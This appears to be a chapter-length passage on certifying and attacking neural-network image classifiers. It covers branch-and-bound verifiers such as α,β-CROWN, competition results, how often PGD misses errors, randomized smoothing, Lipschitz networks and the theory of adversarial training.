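### α,β-CROWN and the size of feasible networks

The leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with the backward linear bounds of CROWN. It runs on graphics processors, which can bound thousands of subproblems at once. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, and the β for the variables that handle the conditions imposed by the splits.

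Such a condition, for example z ≥ 0 for a hidden neuron, is hard to include in the backward pass, which minimizes over the whole perturbation set. But wherever z ≥ 0, the margin m is at least m − βz for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on m − βz over the whole perturbation set is therefore also a lower bound on m where z ≥ 0. Each split neuron gets its own β, which the verifier adjusts to raise the bound. The verifier also adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every genuine on-off pattern satisfies but some of the relaxation's impossible solutions violate. For smaller networks, it can pass its ranges to a mixed-integer solver instead.

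The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what such tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points. On the main set of 16 benchmarks, it proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. The best tools have converged on the same design, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026.

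The time limits for all the instances of a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, so each instance usually gets a few minutes or less. These are some of the image benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
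| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 seconds |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of its instances the adversary could change only one pixel.

These results do not give the adversarial error of any network, because the points compare the tools with one another and the instances are not random test images. The best tool on a benchmark gets full marks even if it leaves many instances undecided. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, its proposers chose networks trained with CROWN and removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. For the vision transformers, they also removed the images on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an error. Choosing networks trained with CROWN makes verification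 easier, while removing these images makes it harder.

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the top verifiers complement one another, and that in the 2022 competition two tools with competitive results each solved many instances that the other could not. Combining proofs from different verifiers therefore narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on adversarial error.

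### How many errors PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their exact verifier on the same test images. For five MNIST networks, the verifier reached a definite answer for all 10,000 images. Four are small convolutional networks of the same design, each trained with Wong and Kolter's bound at a different ε. The fifth is a fully connected network trained on PGD examples.

| Training | ε | Clean error | Attack error (PGD) | Adversarial error | Missed by PGD |
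|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 points |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 points |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 points |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 points |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0.71 points |

The last column overstates PGD's performance because the adversarial error includes images that the network misclassifies without any change, which count as successes for any attack. Among the remaining errors, PGD missed about 11% in the first row, 18% in the second, 21% in the third, 43% in the fourth and 12% in the last.

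The verifier left a few images undecided on two CIFAR-10 networks, so the error that PGD missed is known only to within a range. It was between 1.6 and 2.0 percentage points on one network at ε = 2/255, and between 0.8 and 1.1 points on the other at ε = 8/255.

The missed errors were mostly those that needed a change almost as large as ε. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the size of the smallest harmful change and ran PGD once on each from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the smallest harmful change approached ε. Their explanation is that fewer starting points usually lead to an error near the edge of the perturbation set. The example network behaves in the same way. Its smallest harmful change is 0.857, and the share of random starts that lead to the error falls from 33% at ε = 1.5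 to 25% at ε = 1 and 22% at ε = 0.9.

This pattern suggests how a network could appear robust to PGD when it is not. Tjeng and colleagues note that someone could train the network to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just below ε.

A single run of PGD is a weak test by today's standards, and more restarts or AutoAttack would probably have found some of the missed errors. On the certified CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench described earlier, AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.40% of the images. PGD missed more than that on both CIFAR-10 networks here, although these are different networks from the RobustBench model.

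### How far attacks overshoot the smallest change

Two other comparisons measure distance instead of error. They ask how much larger the attack's change is than the smallest change that works.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a fully connected MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images, they used Carlini and Wagner's attack to try to make the network predict each of the nine other digits. The attack minimises the distance from the original image plus a penalty that disappears once the network predicts the target digit. Starting from the attack's result, they used Reluplex, an early complete verifier, to check whether an adversarial example existed within a given distance. They repeated this check in a binary search to find the smallest such distance to within 0.001.

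In the max norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network, and the true minimum change was on average 11.6% below the attack's result. On a version of the network trained on PGD examples, it finished 81 searches, and the average gap was again 11.6%. The gap was much larger for some images. For a 9 on the second network, it was between 21% and 47%, depending on the target digit. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example for most targets. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much, but taking a small step towards that example did.

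The same runs show whether adversarial training made the network more robust or only hid its errors from the attack. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, so the gain in robustness was real for these images. The attack alone gave almost the same factor, with an increase from 0.042 to 0.18.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, using three kinds of training. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For about 2,250 test images per dataset, they took the closest adversarial example found by any of seven attacks, one of which just added random noise. They then computed the true minimum distance with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The whole process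 took about 45,000 CPU core-hours.

The pool's average distance was 4.1% too high on MNIST and 2.2% too high on CIFAR-10. The difference was less than 1/255, one grey level in an 8-bit image, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. A quicker version of the pool, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, did about as well, with averages 4.7% and 2.0% too high. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number, and three well-chosen attacks predicted the true distance nearly as well as all seven.

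The overshoot was also regular enough that a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the attack's estimate. The corrected figure may be accurate on average, but it is not a guarantee for any individual input, and the line may not fit other kinds of network.

A distance that is 4% too high causes a missed error only when ε lies between the true distance and the one the attack found. At ε = 0.1, this affects only images whose smallest harmful change is between about 0.096 and 0.1, so the number of missed errors depends on how many images fall in that range. A constant overshoot of 4% could hardly explain the 9.76 points that PGD missed at ε = 0.4, because nearly a tenth of all test images would have to lie between 0.385 and 0.4. More likely, single runs of PGD were far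 from optimal on many images where a pool of attacks would have come closer.

### Searching over patterns of active neurons

The search used by a complete verifier can also serve as an attack. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) search over patterns of active and inactive neurons instead of over images. The network is linear within the region defined by each complete pattern, so a linear programme can find the exact lowest margin there.

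An ordinary verifier is badly suited to finding adversarial examples because it usually splits the part with the worst bound first. This gives a wide, shallow tree, while adversarial examples turn up at the bottom. BaB-Attack therefore moves down the tree quickly by fixing several neurons at once. It bounds every resulting part, discards those with positive bounds, and picks a limited number of the others at random, favouring the most negative bounds. When enough neurons are fixed, a mixed-integer solver searches the most promising parts.

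BaB-Attack also uses failed attacks. It runs PGD from many random starts and keeps the points with the smallest positive margins. Starting from such a near miss, it frees some neurons, keeps the rest fixed, and has the solver search similar activation patterns for an error. It also looks for activation states that many near misses share and fixes the corresponding neurons in those states early in the main search.

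Zhang's talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* describes testing BaB-Attack on images that no verifier could prove robust and for which neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts could find an error. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for some of them. It was about ten times as fast as giving the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, but slower than gradient attacks.

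A very thorough conventional attack can therefore miss errors on ordinary images even when no defence is designed to obstruct it. But the researchers tested only images on which everything else had failed, so the success rate does not measure how common such errors are in a whole test set. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN, where it can raise the lower bound on the error while the verifier reduces the upper bound.

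### Which networks have exact answers

All these comparisons require networks that a complete verifier can handle, which depends on more than size. Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in several MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The last column gives the share of images that the verifier left undecided after 20 minutes on each.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, average | Average time | Undecided |
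|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, Wong and Kolter's bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional, Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds | 0% |
| Small convolutional, PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds | 3.00% |
| One hidden layer, first semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds | 16.45% |

The largest network is much easier to verify than the smallest, because Wong and Kolter's training leaves fewer than 1% of its neurons unstable. The second and third networks have the same design, but verifying the one trained on PGD examples takes almost 40 times as long.

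Removing small weights can make a network much easier to verify. In the network with one hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest quarter of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. Clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of undecided images fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The bounds on adversarial error narrowed from 14.36–30.81% to 15.03–18.26%. Because this is a different network, the result does not determine the original's adversarial error, but it suggests that many of the original's undecided images were robust.

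*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the same limit for branch and bound. Splitting works well when few neurons are unstable, because each split simplifies the problem a lot. It becomes less effective on larger networks and on those not trained for certification. The top networks on RobustBench are large and were not trained for certification, and no one has exact answers for them.

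Even on a suitable network, the images that a verifier can solve exactly may not be typical. Carlini, Katz and colleagues got no exact answer for 52 of the 90 max-norm searches on their ordinary network. Marro and Lombardi excluded the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver did not reach the optimum. The unsolved cases probably involve more unstable neurons, and so more linear pieces on which a gradient attack can go wrong. If so, the average overshoots of 2% to 12% understate the attacks' error.

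The cases where the true error is known give no correction factor for large networks, because PGD missed between 0.3 and 9.8 points of error on networks with the same design and kind of training. Most of the networks studied are also far less accurate on clean inputs than current models.

### How hard the problem is in theory

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Attacking a classifier is in NP because one run of the network checks a proposed point. Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking ReLU classifiers is also NP-hard, so a fast method that always succeeded would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

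The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into an attack. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or not b or c" fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The neuron relu(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the outputs of one such neuron per clause and change its prediction only when the sum is zero. A few more neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Any adversarial example then gives a solution to the logic problem. One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks consists of networks like this, built from formulas that have up to 100 variables and answers known in advance.

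Proving that an input is robust is the complementary problem. A misclassified point is a short proof that an input is not robust, but no known form of proof is always short when the input is robust.

Making a network robust through training appears to be even harder. The trainer must determine whether weights exist that make every allowed change harmless, whereas an attacker only has to determine whether a harmful change exists. Marro and Lombardi prove that the trainer's problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, even for a single input. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step. Most researchers believe it is strictly larger than NP, but no one has proved it.

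The theorem assumes a rule that determines which weights are allowed. Without one the question would be trivial, because a network with all-zero weights gives every input the same answer and is therefore perfectly robust. Marro and Lombardi offer the result as a reason why attackers have so often beaten defences. That is plausible, but the theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas. The defences broken in 2018 and 2020 had more specific faults, such as misleading gradients, which weakened the attacks used to test them.

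The result also does not cover defences that act when the classifier is in use. Marro and Lombardi describe one, Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on every input and rejects the input if a point within ε gets a different prediction. If an adversary changes the prediction by moving x to a point x′ no more than ε away, then x is itself a point within ε of x′ with a different prediction, so Counter-Attack rejects x′. Each check is NP-hard, but fooling the system with a change larger than ε is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so in theory the attacker has the harder task. Running an exact attack on every input is feasible only for networks like those in the tables above.

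All known complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. Until recently, a standard argument that this was unavoidable relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Since 3-SAT formulas can be translated into networks, verification would have needed exponential time too. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so this argument no longer holds. Attacking ReLU networks remains NP-hard. The refutation does not by itself give a faster verifier, because writing a verification problem as a 3-SAT formula can take far more variables than the network has unstable neurons.

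## Certificates from random smoothing and Lipschitz constants

The verifiers described so far follow the perturbation set through every neuron, so they take longer on larger networks. Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks avoid this by limiting how fast the classifier's output can change as the input moves. Randomised smoothing creates the limit by adding noise to the input, while Lipschitz networks have it built into their weights. Both work most naturally with Euclidean distance (ℓ2) and have produced certificates for ImageNet classifiers with hundreds of millions of parameters.

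### A vote over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. The prediction g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return for x plus Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each coordinate with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A for a noisy copy of x with probability p > 1/2. An adversary who moves x by δ also moves every noisy copy by δ. The smoothed prediction stays A if f still returns A for more than half of them. The proof assumes nothing about f except p, so it requires finding the worst classifier consistent with p.

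The worst classifier returns B at the points that become most likely, relative to before, when the cloud moves. These are the points furthest along the direction of δ, so the boundary between A and B is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For f to return A with probability p, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving x brings it closer by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, and the probability of A falls to

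Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up. This holds for f of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can follow from the probabilities alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

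### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p. It exceeds the true p with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
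4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

For example, with σ = 0.5 and a lower confidence bound of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Step 2 needs new copies because the estimate would otherwise be too high for a class that won the first vote partly by luck. Abstentions, wrong classes and radii smaller than ε all count towards the certified error.

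Even if f returns the same class for all n copies, the confidence bound is only α^(1/n), which limits the radius. For 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 1.91 for σ = 0.5. With the same σ, the limit would be 1.60 for 10,000 copies and 2.17 for a million. Certifying much larger radii therefore takes more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best σ was 0.25 for a radius of 0.5 and 1 for a radius of 3. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% with the smaller σ to 44% with the larger.

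*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) calls this kind of method probabilistic verification, because it may certify an input that is not robust, with probability at most α. Across a test set, the expected share of false certificates is at most 0.1%, so the certified error could be slightly too low to be a true upper bound. The sampling error from using a limited number of test images is usually larger. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

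The smoothed classifier must also sample noisy copies of an image to make an ordinary prediction. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An adversary can also cause abstentions by moving an image close to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be almost tied.

### The certificate covers the smoothed classifier

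The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. The example network from the earlier sections classifies its input correctly between −6/7 and 2. With σ = 0.5 and x = 0, about 95.7% of noisy copies fall in that range, and the certified radius is 0.857, almost exactly the distance to the nearest error. Suppose f also misclassified everything between 0.10 and 0.11. Few noisy copies would land there, so p would fall only to 94.9% and the radius to 0.82. g would still be right at 0.1, but anyone who deployed f relying on this certificate would be vulnerable to an attack of size 0.1.

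Too much noise can also make a robust classifier fragile. With σ = 2, only 50.7% of the noisy copies of x = 0 stay in the correct range, and the certified radius is 0.036. The smoothed classifier is wrong below about −0.11, although the original network is correct down to −6/7.

The base classifier must therefore be accurate on noisy images, and ordinary training does not achieve this. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, applied smoothing with σ = 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. The smoothed classifier gave the correct class without abstaining for only 8.4% of images, compared with 63.4% after training with noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) avoids retraining the classifier by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise.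 The existing proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier f.

### The radius from a Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. Smoothing any classifier makes Φ⁻¹(p) a Lipschitz function of the input, with constant at most 1/σ. In the two-class case, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero at the decision boundary, so dividing its value at x by 1/σ gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) again.

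For an ordinary network, the Lipschitz function is the list of scores. If the input moves by δ, the list moves by at most L‖δ‖ in Euclidean distance. The gap s_y − s_j shrinks fastest when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Each then moves by at most L‖δ‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change if

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

Once L is known, one forward pass gives the margin and therefore the certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also gives the formula for other norms. In the max norm, the divisor is 2L, where L is also measured in that norm.

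A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard residual network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's L must be at least 100. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gives it a certified radius of 0.24.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so researchers usually multiply the layers' constants to get an upper bound. An affine layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is at most 1. The product equals L only if every layer can stretch the same change by its maximum, which is rarely possible because the direction that one layer stretches most is usually not the one that the next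 layer does.

In the example network, the first layer stretches a change by at most √2 and the last by at most 4.03, so their product bounds the slope of the margin by 5.70, but the steepest slope is 4. Because the network outputs the margin directly, the certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, with no extra factor of √2. At x = 0, where the margin is 1, the product gives a radius of 0.175. The exact constant would give 0.25, still well below the true distance of 0.857, because a global constant includes steep slopes far from the input. Errors in the product compound with depth. Overestimating the stretch of each of 50 layers by 10% makes the product too high by a factor of 117.

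### Building the constant into the architecture

Lipschitz networks avoid most of this looseness by giving every layer a constant of 1, which makes the product 1 at any depth. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the bound does not overestimate the size of a change after each multiplication. The network must still learn large margins, because small margins give small radii.

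Brau and colleagues group the methods by how they enforce the constraint. A penalty in the training loss pushes the matrices towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Another approach computes each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ for a square matrix θ. A third approach restricts each training step to the set of orthogonal matrices. ReLUs discard negative values, so many designs instead use activations that preserve lengths, such as taking absolute values or sorting pairs of values. The standard attention layer of a transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

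Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built the largest of these networks. They update orthogonal matrices directly and replace convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features by one position. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. These simpler operations let them train a network with 2 billion parameters, while earlier Lipschitz networks for ImageNet had fewer than 100 million. They used two machines with eight H100 processors each, and training took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes per pass over ImageNet on one such machine.

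The certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant L, so underestimating L can produce false certificates. Power iteration, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small. Rounding can also make certificates false. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program. The program's proof assumed exact arithmetic, but the network ran with rounding.

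### Estimates that certify nothing

A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only a ball around the input, can give a much larger radius than a global one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that the gap s_y − s_j divided by its steepest slope in the ball is a lower bound on the distortion needed to reach class j, up to the radius of the ball. Finding the steepest slope is another hard maximisation, so their CLEVER score estimates it from gradients at random points using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

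The CLEVER score can be computed for ImageNet networks and broadly agrees with the distortions that attacks find. But it is not a certificate, because the estimated maximum slope may be too low, which makes the score too high. In the example network, the steepest slope within a distance of 1 is 3.5, which gives a valid bound of 0.286. If every sampled point is to the right of −0.5, the largest sampled slope is only 0.5 and the estimated radius is capped at 1, the radius of the ball, even though the network misclassifies closer points. As with random starts for PGD, ten random points all miss the steep part 5.6% of the time, and in an image with thousands of coordinates the steepest part could be much harder to sample. A CLEVER score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound and can't be used in the bracket.

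Lin and colleagues propose a faster form of smoothing and call its results certificates, but it has a similar weakness. Their method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image and samples from an approximate distribution of its outputs. The confidence bound covers the error from this sampling but not the error from the approximation.

Their own figures suggest that the second error is large. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, they report certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5 for a network trained without noise. Certifying that radius requires the network to classify at least 84% of an image's noisy copies correctly. When they measured this directly for such a network, using ordinary smoothing, only 0.8% of images passed. Sampling error with 100,000 copies per image is far too small to explain the difference.

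### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) improved smoothing with a denoiser by training the classifier on images that the denoiser had restored badly. The table compares its results with those of the 2022 version and LipNeXt. All radii are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and method | Parameters | Radius | Certified accuracy | Passes per image |
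|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | 0.14, 0.28, 0.42 | 81.7%, 68.6%, 55.8% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, denoised smoothing, 2025 | 50 million for the denoiser, plus a 110-layer classifier | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 69.6%, 62.8%, 54.6%, 46.6% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 41.2% | 1 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 1 | 22.4% | 1 |
| ImageNet, denoised smoothing, 2022 | 552 million + 305 million | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1% | 10,000 |
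| ImageNet, denoised smoothing, 2025 | 552 million + 87 million | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 74%, 64%, 56% | 10,000 |

On ImageNet, smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy at radius 1 than Lipschitz networks do. Even Cohen and colleagues' 2019 classifier, a standard 50-layer network trained with noise, reached 37%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. This is probably because smoothing puts no limit on how sharply the base network's output can change, whereas a Lipschitz network's output must change slowly everywhere.

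The two methods are closer on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt certifies 68.6% of images at radius 0.28, and denoised smoothing certifies 69.6% at radius 0.25. LipNeXt is much more accurate on unaltered images (92.7% against 75.2%), but smoothing keeps more of its accuracy as the radius grows.

Other smoothing methods have higher reported figures on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv, from 2019, reached 74.9% at radius 0.25. Lin and colleagues list 78.4% at radius 0.5 for UCAN, a 2025 method that uses different amounts of noise in different coordinates. Such noise certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball, so the 78.4% may be for a different perturbation set.

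The improvement on ImageNet between 2022 and 2025 is less certain than it looks in the table, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images. Their 74% at radius 0.5 has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so it is not clearly better than the earlier 71.1%, which came from 1,000 images. But the gain at radius 1.5, from 38.1% to 56%, is too large to be due to chance alone.

Researchers use such small samples because smoothing takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, so certifying all 50,000 validation images would have taken 64 days on their graphics processor. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical. A Lipschitz certificate takes one pass and has no such chance of being false if the value of L is valid. With either method, a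 certificate for a new input shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*.

### Why these radii say little about the max norm

Most of the attack results in earlier sections use the max norm, whose perturbation set is a cube instead of a ball. With d coordinates, the cube's corners are at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its center. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, and ε = 8/255, this distance is 1.74. That is larger than every CIFAR-10 radius in the table, so none of those balls contains the cube. The cube does not contain the balls either. For example, the ball of radius 72/255, or 0.28, includes images in which a single value has changed by 9ε. LipNeXt's 68.6% at that radius therefore cannot be compared with the 32.24% that a verifier proved for a RobustBench model in the max norm.

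A Euclidean certificate of radius R covers a cube with ε = R/√d, but this ε is usually tiny. For LipNeXt's radius of 72/255, it is 1.3/255. Gaussian smoothing cannot do better using the class probabilities alone, because Cohen and colleagues' tightness result shows that those probabilities certify a ball and nothing outside it.

An ImageNet input with 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so √d is 388. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible certified radius is 1.91, which covers a cube with ε of only about 1.25/255. Certifying ε = 4/255 would take a Euclidean radius of 6.1 and therefore a σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white.

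Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed a limit to this for the max norm in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. For a noise distribution to certify a max-norm radius ε for every base classifier, given a fixed gap between the probabilities of the top two classes, the standard deviation of the noise in almost every pixel must grow at least in proportion to ε√d.

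Higher resolution can partly offset this limit because it lets images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise but preserves any change shared by all four. Doubling an image's width and height therefore roughly doubles both √d and the σ it can tolerate, so the achievable max-norm radius stays about the same instead of shrinking. The theorem also applies only to certificates that must hold for every base classifier. It does not rule out methods that use the network's weights, such as Lipschitz bounds measured in the max norm or the relaxations described earlier.

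## What training on approximate worst cases does to the true robust risk

Attacks and certificates evaluate a network with fixed weights. To make a network robust, most researchers use adversarial training, which runs an attack inside the training loop. The attack only approximates the worst case, so training against it may lower the loss the attack finds without lowering the robust risk.

### The training loop and Danskin's theorem

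Mądry and colleagues train a network as follows.

1. Take a batch of training inputs.
2. For each input x, run PGD from a random start to find a point x* in the perturbation set with a high loss.
3. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x*, y) with respect to the weights θ, treating x* as fixed, and average it over the batch.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

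For CIFAR-10 they used seven attack steps at ε = 8/255, so each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. They saw no benefit from restarting the attack several times per batch, because every input gets a new random start on each pass through the data.

Line 3 treats x* as fixed, although the worst point can move when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is legitimate. For one input, let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the perturbation set, and let φ′(θ; d) be the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in the direction d. Suppose the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and the gradient of L with respect to θ is continuous. Then

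φ′(θ; d) = the largest value of d · ∇_θ L(θ, x*, y) over all maximisers x*.

A maximiser is any point that attains the highest loss. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss at that point.

The linear classifier from the first section confirms this. Its worst-case logistic loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). If no weight is zero, differentiating this formula with respect to w gives the same result as fixing the worst point, x − εy sign(w), and differentiating the ordinary loss there. If a weight w_i is zero, the score does not depend on coordinate i, so every allowed change to that coordinate gives the same loss, and ‖w‖₁ is not differentiable with respect to w_i.

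As a corollary of the theorem, Mądry and colleagues showed that the negative gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction for φ if it is not zero, so a sufficiently small step in that direction would lower the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that two of the assumptions fail in practice. First, ReLUs make the gradient discontinuous, but only on a set of measure zero, which Mądry and colleagues expected training never to hit. Second, PGD finds local maxima instead of global ones. To address this, they considered only a part of the perturbation set in which the point PGD found has the highest loss. The step then lowers the highest loss within that part.

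*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but that adversarial training still seems to give good robustness in practice.

### When the search returns the wrong point

On the example network with ε = 1, an attack that starts at x = 0 ends at x = 1, although the true worst point is x = −1. Suppose training changes only the two output weights, v1 = −0.5 and v2 = −4, in

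m = 1.5 + v1 h1 + v2 h2.

At x = 1, h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so the gradient step changes v1 but not v2. At x = −1, h1 is 0 and h2 is 0.5, so the margin there depends on v2 but not v1. Training at x = 1 therefore leaves the margin at x = −1, the true worst point, at −0.5.

With the logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1, nine steps raise v1 from −0.5 to −0.008. The loss at the attack's point falls from 0.47 to 0.20, while the true worst-case loss stays at 0.97. In Mądry and colleagues' terms, training has lowered the highest loss on the part of the interval between −0.5 and 1. They expected this to make the model more robust if the attack's point is a true adversarial example, but x = 1 is not one.

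The tenth step makes v1 positive, which reverses the slope at x = 0. The next attack therefore moves left to x = −1, where the loss is 0.97. Training now raises v2, and the error disappears once v2 exceeds −3. Training exposes the error only because v1, the weight it was changing, also controls the slope at the starting point. Random starts would probably expose it sooner, since one in four leads to x = −1 from the beginning. If only one start in a million led to the error, 200 passes over the data would almost certainly miss it.

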